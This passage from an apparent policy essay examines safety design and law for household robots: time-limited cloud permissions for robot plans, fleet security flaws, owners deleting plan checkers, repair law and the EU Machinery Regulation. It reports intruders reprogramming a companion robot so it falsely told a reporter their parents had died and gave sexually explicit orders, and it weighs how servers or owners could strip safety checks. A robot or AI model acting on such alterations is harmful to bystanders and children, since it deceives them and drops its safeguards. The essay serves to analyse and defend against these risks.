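2. The robot sends the number, its proposed plan and its world model to the provider.
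3. The provider checks the plan. If it is safe, the provider signs a permission that contains the number, some limits and an expiry time.
4. The safety controller verifies the signature and lets the motors run within those limits until the timer reaches the expiry time.

As in attestation, the random number stops the owner from reusing an old answer. The owner can't extend a permission by changing the robot's clock either, because the controller uses its own timer. The limits should be ones the controller can measure, such as a lower speed and a maximum load for one trip.

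The designer then has to choose how long a permission lasts. The table is for a robot that works continuously and moves at 0.5 metres per second.

| Permission lasts | Requests a day | Distance covered on one approval | When the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 43,200 | 1 metre | The robot stops in the middle of almost any task |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 15 metres | It can usually finish crossing a flat |
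| 10 minutes | 144 | 300 metres | It can finish most chores |
| 24 hours | 1 | No practical limit | It works through most outages |

A provider that issues 24-hour permissions can't know every plan in advance, so it is approving the robot and its software for the day. It could still suspend an account, but the robot might keep working for up to a day afterwards. Permissions could last much longer for a robot dusting shelves, but about 30 seconds seems right for one handling hot oil.

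When a permission expires, the robot should refuse new tasks but keep its balance and continue avoiding people while it puts down its load somewhere safe and parks. Cutting the motors would carry the same risks as an emergency stop. The provider can make it easier to stop safely by approving a way to end each plan along with the plan itself, such as returning a pan to the stove if the connection fails while the robot is carrying it.

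After parking, the robot could still offer a few harmless functions offline. These must not include anything the cloud checker would have refused, or the owner could avoid the checker by unplugging the router. But if the robot does almost nothing offline, owners with bad internet connections will want to remove the whole arrangement.

Like the inline layout described earlier, all of this relies on the safety controller being the only route to the motors.

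### Switching to a local model

The owner of a programmable robot can sometimes switch planners just by pointing the robot's software at another model, but it is unclear how much worse the other model will be.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

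Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

These figures understate the gap for a model that has to run in someone's home. Kimi K3, which shares its base with K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what the larger Jetson Orin NX has. The owner would have to rent a server or use a much smaller model.

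But a smaller model may be good enough. Taking a pan to the table needs only four named actions. In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o planned all the harmless tasks successfully, and the best open models overtook GPT-4o long ago. The open π0.5 model completed about 97% of its simulated kitchen tasks. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, though its figures are for computer work.

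Handling objects is harder than planning, and general benchmarks don't measure it. If a company's closed model could reliably cook dinner and no open model could, some owners would accept the company's safety checker rather than lose access to the model. Using the best model may also matter more for safety than for usefulness, because noticing an unusual hazard takes broader knowledge than carrying a pan. An owner who switches to a weaker local model could lose the checker and also get a planner that misses more hazards.

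Many owners will keep using the provider's planner because it came with the robot and works. Cloud checks can therefore prevent many accidents, though they do little to stop someone determined to cause harm.

### When the company closes or changes its terms

A cloud robot needs its provider to stay in business. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, closed in late 2024. Moxie's conversations depended on outside services, and a robot like that can't talk for long after its maker stops paying for them. Time described a similar failure in Musio, an early talking toy that could still blink but couldn't speak at a restaurant table where it had no Wi-Fi connection.

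If the plan checker runs on the same servers as the planner, every robot loses both when the company closes, even if its owner wanted to keep the checker. Some owners will install local planners to keep using their expensive machines, but these planners may have no checker, and nobody will be left to issue new rules.

A provider can also withhold functions for reasons unrelated to safety. In *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, Davis (2026) complains that subscription-only features ruin a $700 robot pet. If a household robot's safety checks required a subscription, an owner who stopped paying might lose them.

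Some owners of robot vacuums have already stopped using the maker's cloud. Valetudo, a free program, runs on the vacuum and replaces the maker's servers, so maps of the home stay in the home. It generally leaves the maker's navigation software in place, including the routines that keep the vacuum from falling down the stairs. These owners wanted privacy and a vacuum that would keep working, and they lost little safety because the safety functions were on the machine. If the vacuum's only safety check had been in the cloud, leaving the cloud would have removed it.

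Privacy is a good reason to run a robot's model locally. The robot Moxie recorded what children said and did and shared it with companies such as Google and OpenAI, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* (2023). A cloud checker can detect a child on the floor only if the robot sends it data showing that the child is there. The robot could send a list of objects and people instead of camera images, but the list would still show who was at home and what they were doing.

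### One flaw, thousands of robots

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave access to their live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of using it.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises a more worrying discovery by Azdoufal, which The Verge published in October 2026. Eiliko is a small talking companion robot. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, and found more than 31,000 profiles of children. Azdoufal could also change the robots' behaviour through the service. After Azdoufal altered the memory of an Eiliko that a Verge reporter had bought, the robot falsely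 told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, the robot gave sexually explicit orders.

Some of Eiliko's safeguards survived the changes, and it still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. Azdoufal demonstrated the changes on a single robot, so the claim that an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once is Azdoufal's assessment. If it is right, one person could remove safeguards from 68,000 robots, much as an owner can remove a checker from one. If the altered robots had arms, they could also cause physical harm.

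Robots can also be vulnerable without the cloud. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. The robots all used the same built-in keys, and an infected robot could take over others nearby without using the internet. The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published in September, after the company had stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes.

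A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, revealed a new way to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Part of the problem was a cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any customer who logged in, without checking that the customer owned the robot. Unitree corrected this on its servers in July 2026. At the end of August, The Hacker News had still found no confirmed fix for the robot's own software (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, which Laflamme hadn't tested. The cloud service had made the robot less secure, but it was also the easiest part to repair.

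Intruders can also remove a robot's safety functions. In 2017, the security company IOActive remotely disabled key safety features on robot arms that work beside people, according to Fortune (2017). A newer database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software suggests that remote access is still the most common weakness. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, an attacker could use 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Researchers may look harder for remote flaws, which would raise their share. Among 255 flaws specific to robots, only half had a confirmed fix.

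### Should the cloud be able to give orders?

The strongest argument for local control is that a home robot shouldn't send its view of the home to a company, stop working when the internet goes down, or obey whoever breaks into the company's servers. Owners sometimes also have to protect their robots from the maker's mistakes. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." He advises Unitree owners to keep their robots on isolated networks. If an owner does this by disconnecting the robot from the internet, the robot can't reach a cloud checker.

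The strongest argument for cloud control is that it can protect people who didn't choose the robot and have no say in its software, such as a babysitter or a child. The provider can keep checking the robot's plans even when the owner would prefer that it didn't. It can also correct a dangerous mistake in every home within hours, and that power may bring some legal liability.

In the invented example, about 10,000 of the 100,000 owners would delete a local checker if they could. For a rough comparison, suppose a cloud checker stops all of them, but there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes over the whole fleet. That averages 1,000 hijacked robots a year, a tenth as many as would lack a checker under local control. But if a takeover happened, one hostile person would command all 100,000 robots and could do far more damage than 10,000 owners who deleted the checker because it annoyed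 them.

A provider can keep most of the benefit and avoid much of this risk by giving its servers only the power to veto plans. The planner would run in the home, the servers would approve or refuse its plans, and the safety controller would enforce speed and force limits that no message from the servers could raise. An intruder on the servers could stop every robot or approve bad plans, but couldn't start a movement. The update system needs the same restriction, because anyone who can replace the controller's firmware remotely can lift its limits. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates, which could let an outsider alter an update that the robot would still trust. Nobody had publicly shown how to deliver such an update to a robot, but the weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling.

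## Should owners be able to change a robot's safety software?

Suppose a household robot's camera breaks and the owner fits a cheaper one from another company. The robot won't move, because its safety controller accepts only cameras that the maker has approved. Another owner wants to delete the rule that makes their robot carry hot oil the long way round. Both owners have to get past the same kind of lock. Manufacturers usually defend locks by citing owners who want to remove safety rules, while repair campaigners cite owners who want to fix their robots.

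### The manufacturers' case

The best argument for a lock is that a babysitter or a visiting child never agreed to the risk and wouldn't know that the owner had removed the oil rule. This argument holds even if the owner is an excellent programmer.

Manufacturers also argue that unqualified people make dangerous changes by mistake. They have fought hardest over medical devices. IPWatchdog's *Right-to-Repair* (2022), an opinion article, calls a US decision to let people bypass the locks on such devices for repair "bad news for patient safety". Vehicle makers have made a similar argument. In 2015, Deere and two trade associations opposed letting owners alter vehicle software, arguing that owners could go to an authorised repair shop instead, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Equipment operators can now modify and repair software*.

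An owner can easily make this kind of mistake with a plan checker. The constraint on the pan of oil applies to an action named `pick_up`. If the owner installs a new planner that names the same action `grasp`, the constraint might never take effect, and nothing would look wrong until the robot carried the oil past the child.

Makers also worry about being blamed. If an altered robot burns someone, the victim will probably sue the maker, which may have trouble proving what the owner changed.

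### The repair movement's case

Repair campaigners reply that locks let manufacturers charge what they like for repairs. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, told the US Copyright Office that locks had forced it to choose between the manufacturer's expensive servicing and a device that didn't work. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) also cites AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, which said that manufacturers license and sell their servicing software separately from the machine. A lock that keeps out unqualified people therefore also protects that income. In *Right to Repair*, Perzanowski calls manufacturers' appeals to intellectual property "little more than a smokescreen" for limiting competition.

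Robots will need a lot of repairs. When iFixit tested Unitree's Go2 on stairs, the robot dog's neck cracked. Its laser scanner, which detects obstacles, sits deep inside the frame and is hard to replace. If a software lock lets only the maker fit a new scanner, some owners will keep using a robot with a faulty one. A lock meant to protect people can therefore make a robot more dangerous.

Campaigners also point to products whose makers no longer exist. When Embodied closed, owners of its Moxie robots had no authorised repairer. Deere's proposal to send people to an authorised shop works only while such a shop exists.

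Locks can also hide what a machine is doing. The digital rights group EFF and its allies told the Copyright Office that repair and tinkering include diagnosing unwanted behaviour, such as intrusions on privacy. Researchers had to get past encryption to study the software on Unitree's G1 humanoid, and a stronger lock might have stopped them.

The broadest argument for letting owners change safety software is that people should control what they own. In comments published by TechNation, Nathan Proctor of the consumer group US PIRG objects to companies using "a quirk in copyright law" to stop people from repairing their own devices. This argument is persuasive when the owner bears the consequences, as with a tablet, but weaker for a robot carrying hot oil, because owning something doesn't normally include a right to endanger other people with it.

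### What the safety evidence covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, examined the manufacturers' arguments for restricting repairs in *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress. The report drew mainly on public comments and research that the FTC had requested for a 2019 workshop. SEMA News lists the manufacturers' six kinds of justification as intellectual property, safety, cybersecurity, liability and reputation, design choices, and quality of service. The FTC found "scant evidence" to support them. On liability, according to iFixit, it found that manufacturers had provided no empirical evidence that faulty repairs by others would harm them.

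The finding is strong evidence against the claim that independent repair is dangerous in general, since manufacturers had a strong incentive to present evidence of danger if they had it. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration was more cautious about medical devices, finding too little evidence to say whether independent servicing posed a widespread risk.

But the FTC studied repair, mostly of cars and mobile phones. Replacing a phone's battery makes the phone work as it did before, whereas deleting the oil rule changes how the robot works. The FTC's finding supports the owner with the broken camera but doesn't settle whether the neighbour should be able to delete the rule. The evidence on removal is less reassuring, since the Czech riders who had modified their e-bikes crashed more often than other riders.

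US law on vehicle emissions already distinguishes between repairing emission controls and removing them. EPA (2026) explains that its rules give independent shops and individual owners the information they need to use the diagnostic systems for these controls. But federal law forbids them to remove the controls. A robot maker could likewise publish everything needed to diagnose and replace a safety sensor while locking the software rules that use it.

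In January 2025, the FTC sued Deere over repair restrictions, alleging that the company gave the full version of its repair software only to authorised dealers.

### Breaking a lock under US copyright law

In the United States, the main law against breaking digital locks is a copyright law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so encryption on a robot's safety controller can count as such a measure, whether it protects children or the maker's repair business. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

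Many owners of programmable robots can remove the safety software without circumventing a digital lock, for example by using their own password to delete RoboGuard from their own computer.

If a robot's software has a lock, the owner may need a copyright exemption to bypass it. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, decides which uses to exempt for the next three. In 2021, campaigners asked for an exemption to diagnose, maintain, repair and modify devices that contain software. The Register recommended one for consumer devices but dropped "modify", which would have covered both infringing and non-infringing changes, according to IP Update's *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them.

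| Current exemption | What it permits | Would it help a home robot's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Yes, to replace a camera; no, to delete a working safety rule |
| Cars, boats and farm machines | Diagnosis, repair and modification | Probably not, even for a robot on wheels |
| Voice assistants | Running other software or removing software | Possibly, for a desktop robot that mainly takes spoken commands |
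| Security research | Good-faith testing for flaws and correcting them | Yes, with a lawfully acquired robot and precautions against harm |

The vehicle exemption includes modification, according to an iFixit renewal petition. Copyright law therefore gives a farmer more freedom to alter a tractor's software than a family has to alter a robot's, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. The Librarian did take some account of safety, delaying the first version of the vehicle exemption by a year so that other regulators could prepare. Using any exemption is also no defence against other laws.

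The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not selling or publishing tools that break it, which section 1201 bans separately. This ban could matter more than the rest of section 1201, because one published tool can unlock thousands of robots. But it also applies to repair tools, so an owner who wants to fix a broken camera may have a legal right to bypass the lock but find that nobody can legally supply the tool.

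Courts also disagree about how far the section reaches. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a maker of garage door openers against a rival whose remote control worked with its openers. The court held that circumvention violates the section only if it is reasonably connected to copyright infringement. Another appeals court disagreed in 2010, in a case about software that played a video game automatically. An owner who deletes a safety rule usually copies nothing, so whether the section applies might depend on where the owner lives.

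The rules will probably not change much before 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) shows that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption needs a full review because opponents raised substantial objections. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office is also considering new or expanded exemptions, including some for repair, and the first round of comments closes on 7 December 2026.

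The dispute over medical devices shows how a robot maker might fight the consumer exemption. On 1 September, a federal appeals court ruled that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. AdvaMed then argued that servicing software is a different work from the software that operates the device and has its own locks. The Copyright Office thought this evidence might cast doubt on its earlier reasoning, Gayed reports. A robot maker could sell the program that calibrates a new camera as a separate product and argue that an exemption for the robot's own software doesn't cover it.

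In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office renewed the section 1201 exemption for security research but rejected one for testing generative AI for biased or otherwise harmful output. The Register had narrowed that request to models that run as online services, and concluded that a copyright exemption couldn't remove the real obstacle, the companies' control of their platforms. A researcher therefore still needs the provider's cooperation to study a robot's cloud planner, but usually not to study a downloaded model on a purchased robot. The Librarian wrote that problems such as the right to repair "may require a broader solution" than section 1201.

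### State repair laws

An exemption lets owners try to repair a robot but, unlike state repair laws, doesn't require the maker to help them. Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington have passed such laws, according to Bode's *Repair stories*. The Massachusetts law covers cars. The others generally require makers of the products they cover to offer owners and independent shops the same parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get.

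Whether a home robot qualifies depends on each state's definitions. California's law covers household electronics and appliances with a wholesale price of $50 or more, so a home robot probably counts. If the wholesale price is at least $100, the maker must supply parts and manuals for seven years after it last made that model. Colorado extended its law in 2024 to most consumer technology, which should include a home robot. New York's law covers digital electronics but excludes home appliances, so a court there would have to decide which category a robot that cooks dinner belongs to.

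These laws have exceptions for safety and security. In New York, a maker can supply a complete assembly instead of separate components if poor installation would increase the risk of injury, so a robot maker could sell a whole sealed arm rather than the force sensor inside it. New York also doesn't require makers to hand over passwords or codes that bypass security features. California doesn't require them to help anyone override anti-theft measures that the owner has set.

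None of this gives the neighbour a right to delete the oil rule. The laws cover repair, and treating owners the same as authorised repairers doesn't give owners a key for signing altered firmware, because the repairers normally don't have one.

Oregon, Colorado and Washington go further by restricting parts pairing, in which software rejects a working replacement part because the maker hasn't matched it to that machine. Examples include the lock on the robot's camera and a key that makes a motor drive accept commands only from the original controller. If these laws apply to a home robot, its maker may have to let any repairer pair a working part. The maker could still try to block pairings that remove safety limits, but it would have to tell replacement controllers that have those limits from ones that don't.

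Bode found no enforcement in any of the eight states before August 2026. That month, Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued three electronics makers in Colorado, including one that makes meeting cameras and another that makes payment terminals. If Acme wins, makers of other connected devices will have more reason to comply.

### The EU's repair directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) has applied since 31 July 2026 and requires manufacturers of certain products to repair them at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has expired. Manufacturers must not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. They also can't refuse a repair merely because someone else has repaired the product before.

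Home robots aren't on the list. It includes washing machines, dishwashers, fridges, tumble dryers, screens, phones, tablets, servers, welding equipment and vacuum cleaners, as well as goods with batteries for light vehicles such as e-bikes. Domestic space heaters were added in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. Even robot vacuums aren't covered, because the entry for vacuum cleaners refers to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 666/2013* (2013), which excludes them. The Commission can add home robots only after the EU adopts repairability requirements for them.

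If it did, the owner with the broken camera would benefit, because the maker would have to justify a lock that rejected a compatible camera, provided the camera met EU safety requirements. The rule mentions only intellectual property as a justification, but it allows others, and a maker would argue safety. The maker would need evidence for that argument. According to the directive's preamble, false claims that independent repair creates safety risks can count as an unfair commercial practice.

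The neighbour would still have no case, because EU law defines repair as returning a defective product to a condition in which it fulfils its intended purpose, and a working oil rule isn't a defect. A rule that wrongly blocked every pan might be a defect, and an owner could reasonably ask the maker to fix it.

A smaller part of the directive already applies to home robots. It amends the EU's general law on consumer sales to require that goods sold since 31 July 2026 be as repairable as is normal for their type. A buyer could complain to the seller if a robot were much harder to repair than its competitors. This gives little protection if every maker uses the same locks, because those locks would then be normal.

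### When a software licence forbids the lock

A robot maker can also give up the right to lock its software by using certain free software. Version 2 of the GNU General Public Licence requires companies that distribute a program covered by it to share the source code. TiVo, which made video recorders, shared its code but designed the recorders to reject modified versions. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, responded in 2007 with version 3, which restricts such locks.

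Under version 3, a company that sells or rents out a consumer product containing the licensed software must also supply the "installation information", meaning any keys and instructions needed to run a modified version on that product. The modified version must not stop working solely because someone modified it. The company can still refuse to provide support or a warranty for it. The company also gives up any legal power to treat such changes as illegal circumvention, so it couldn't use section 1201 against an owner who makes them.

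ArduPilot, a popular autopilot for drones, boats and wheeled robots, uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). A company that sold a home robot running ArduPilot and locked out modified versions would break the licence. The core of ROS 2, a widely used set of software libraries for robots, mostly uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a maker lock the finished product. Linux uses version 2 of the GPL, which has no explicit rule about the keys needed to install modified software, though lawyers disagree about what it requires.

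The rule covers only consumer products, so a maker can lock a machine that has only industrial uses. Yet factories, unlike homes, usually have safety staff who could supervise changes. The Free Software Foundation was trying to protect consumers' freedom, and the licence makes no special provision for bystanders.

A maker can still set some safety limits while complying with the licence. It can put the licensed program in permanent memory that neither it nor the owner can change. The maker then doesn't have to supply keys, but it can't fix mistakes in the program. A more practical design keeps ArduPilot open and puts the limits in an independent program on a separate safety controller. This probably doesn't break the licence if the controller enforces the same speed limit on every version of ArduPilot, because no version stops working solely for having been modified. It does break the licence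 if the controller cuts the motors whenever it detects a modified version.

### Four compromises

Designers have several ways to give owners some control without giving them all of it.

| Design | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Locked safety controller beside an open main computer | Owners can change and repair most of the robot | The owner can still delete the oil rule |
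| Changes allowed but logged | Makers fear blame for changes they didn't make | A log doesn't protect the child |
| Keys held by the owner | The maker may disappear or refuse to help | Bystanders have no say |
| Repair mode at reduced power | Repair and research need safety functions off for a while | Some research needs full power |

A locked controller is easiest to justify when it does very little. A limit on speed or force rarely needs updating, and outsiders can test it thoroughly. The maker could publish the source code so that researchers can look for flaws, and let any repair shop pair new parts. This would satisfy the owner with the broken camera and most hobbyists. If the maker went out of business, the limits would keep working, but nobody could correct them without the key.

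Locking the plan checker is much harder to justify. A language model that judges plans will sometimes be wrong, and a family whose robot refuses to bring a grandmother her soup needs a way to correct it. If the checker were fully locked, they would have to persuade the manufacturer to change how the robot works in their own kitchen. A manufacturer could let owners add exceptions to a safety rule for particular objects or rooms without letting them delete it. But enough exceptions would have the same effect as deleting the rule, so this design mainly protects against careless changes.

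**Logging** already exists on phones. Many Samsung phones contain an electronic fuse that blows when someone installs unofficial system software, leaving a permanent record. A similar fuse on a robot could help a maker show that it hadn't supplied the software involved in an accident, and warn someone buying the robot second-hand. But a blown fuse wouldn't show whether the owner had deleted the oil rule or fixed a security flaw. A detailed log could show this, but it would also record what people do at home, so the owner should be able to keep it on the robot and decide who sees it.

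A visible warning would help bystanders more than a log. Google's Pixel phones show a warning at startup after the owner unlocks them to install other system software. A robot's safety controller could keep a red lamp lit while the plan checker is off. A babysitter who saw the lamp could keep a child away from the robot. The lamp wouldn't help a toddler who was alone with the robot, and an owner could cover it with tape.

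**Owner-held keys** keep intruders out and let the owner maintain the checker after the maker closes, but they also let the neighbour sign a version without the oil rule. A family could split the key so that two adults had to approve each change, and either parent could then block the other's experiments. Splitting the key would not protect a lodger, who has no share of it, and would not help in a home with only one adult.

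**A repair mode** has a long history in factories. Many industrial robots have a manual mode that limits them to 0.25 metres per second while a technician holds a switch, and stops them if the technician releases it or squeezes it hard. At that speed, a robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 1 metre per second. A home version could also limit the load, which the motor firmware can estimate, to 100 grams, so the robot couldn't lift a 2-kilogram pan of oil. The mode would end automatically after an hour in case the owner forgot to turn it off.

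In the invented example, a lock left 800 skilled owners with no checker all year, and their robots caused eight accidents. Suppose all 1,000 owners in that group used a repair mode instead, and each had the checker off for 5% of the year. At the same accident rate, their robots would cause one accident every two years while the checker was off, even without counting the effect of the repair mode's lower speed and load.

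The estimate assumes that a repair mode would satisfy these owners. Someone checking a camera would probably be happy with it, but a researcher studying how robots carry heavy pans would need the full load. Makers could offer researchers an unrestricted version, much as Unitree sells its EDU models, but they would have to decide who counts as a researcher. The neighbour wouldn't use a repair mode, because a robot that can lift only 100 grams can't bring dinner to the table.

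## Which laws forbid tampering with a robot's safety functions?

In the European Union and the United States, no general law seems to forbid private owners from deleting a home robot's safety rules, although an owner who recklessly endangers someone can still break ordinary criminal law. Repair laws don't give owners a right to delete a robot's safety rules, but owners don't need that right unless another law forbids the deletion.

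Legislators can require manufacturers to make tampering hard, ban businesses from selling or fitting products that defeat a safety function, or ban owners from tampering. EU machinery law mainly regulates manufacturers, and US vehicle safety law regulates businesses. Both exempt private owners who alter their own machines. US emissions law covers owners too, but the government has mostly enforced it against sellers.

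### What the EU will require of manufacturers

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to protect machines against "corruption", meaning unwanted changes to their software, data or hardware. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III has five main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard.
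- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and adequately protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Hardware that gives access to this software needs similar protection.
- The machine must always be able to show which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software or settings.

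If a manufacturer sells a robot for cooking, a rule that keeps hot oil away from children is probably software that the robot needs to meet the safety requirements. The manufacturer would then have to protect the rule, and the robot would have to record any deletion of it. If an owner installs RoboGuard on a robot sold without a plan checker, the manufacturer does not have to protect RoboGuard.

A related section requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. The log may be used only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, so a babysitter or an insurer has no right under this section to see it. The regulation also doesn't specify where to store the log. If it is stored on the robot's main computer, an owner with administrator access could delete it along with the oil rule.

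It isn't clear how hard manufacturers must make it for owners to tamper. One clause requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", but an owner isn't a third party. Another requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard. An owner who runs the robot is normally its operator, so this clause supports locking the oil rule. But the regulation also provides for some legitimate interventions, and requires only "adequate" protection. A password that the owner knows might not be enough, and a sealed enclosure that destroys its keys would probably be more than the regulation requires.

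The regulation allows a mode similar to the repair mode described earlier. If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, its mode selector must normally switch off all other modes, reduce the risk and let dangerous functions run only while someone holds a control.

Manufacturers have little guidance on these rules. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission released a provisional chapter on corruption in November 2026, but the chapter isn't legally binding. IBF Solutions says a supporting standard, EN 50742, is meant to give manufacturers a method for complying.

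Industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the corruption rules until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). They estimated that compliance would cost over €1 million per platform design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that companies had known about the dangers of remote access for years. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave January 2027 as the rules' starting date.

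The EU's new Machinery Regulation has no transition period. A robot placed on the EU market by 19 January 2027 falls under the older Machinery Directive, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation's requirements therefore won't apply to robots that people already own.

They may not apply to many later home robots either. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. Its preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A court could decide that a home humanoid is a household appliance, or that it is too different from a washing machine to count. If home robots are excluded, the regulation would require a record of software changes for a warehouse robot but not for a home robot, even one that carries hot oil past children.

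### Why the owner is exempt

Some changes to a machine are so important that EU law treats the person who makes them as its manufacturer. The regulation calls such a change a substantial modification. Deleting the oil rule would have to meet four conditions:

1. It happens after the robot has gone on the market or into use, by physical or digital means. Deleting a file qualifies.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. If the manufacturer provides a switch to turn off the rule, this condition probably fails.
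3. It affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing an existing risk. Letting the robot carry oil past a child does so.
4. It makes certain new protection necessary, such as a protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. This is the least certain condition, because the owner could just restore the old rule.

If all four conditions are met, Article 18 normally gives the person who made the change the manufacturer's duties. These include checking that the robot meets the safety requirements, preparing technical documents and formally declaring that it complies.

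But Article 18 of the European Union regulation says that a non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for personal use "shall not be considered to be a manufacturer". The exemption doesn't exclude changes that endanger other people. The neighbour who deletes the oil rule doesn't have to assess the robot again, tell anyone or put the rule back.

The exemption wouldn't apply to a childminder who uses the robot at work, because that is professional use. It also covers only the user's own machine. If the neighbour deletes the rule from a friend's robot as a favour, the neighbour could count as that robot's manufacturer, even though the friend could have deleted it legally.

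This exemption doesn't cover people who build a robot for themselves. Under recital 35, someone who makes a machine for personal use is its manufacturer and has to meet all the related obligations before using it. Someone who prints and assembles a robot arm at home may therefore have to carry out a full safety assessment, while the owner of a 29-kilogram humanoid can delete its safety software without one.

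The difference may exist because a manufacturer has already assessed the humanoid, while nobody has assessed the home-made arm. But that assessment covered the robot with its safety software in place. The regulation also doesn't clearly define when changing a robot becomes building a new one. An owner who keeps the frame but replaces the controller, the motor drives and all the software might count as having built a new robot.

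Article 5 lets EU countries set stricter rules to protect people when someone installs or uses a machine. A country could probably use this power to ban people from running a robot without its safety functions near children, even though the owner who removed them wouldn't count as a manufacturer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, so it should include home robots that the Machinery Regulation excludes. When its main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to protect a product's programs and settings against changes that the user hasn't authorised. This helps an owner whose robot an intruder tries to reprogram, but not a child whose parent deletes the oil rule, because the parent is the user and has authorised the change.

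Under this law too, someone who substantially modifies a product can take on a manufacturer's duties only if they then supply it commercially, so an owner who keeps the altered robot at home does not have those duties.

The EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates developers and companies, also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by then. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

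The Machinery Regulation has special assessment procedures for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether they cover a plan checker like RoboGuard, whose language model doesn't change between updates. If they do, an outside body would have to be involved in assessing the checker. Some manufacturers might then avoid advertising a checker as a safety function, which would weaken the argument that the law requires them to protect it from tampering.

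### US vehicle law binds the repair shop

The United States has regulated tampering most extensively in vehicles. A federal law, reproduced in GovInfo's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling vehicle safety equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard.

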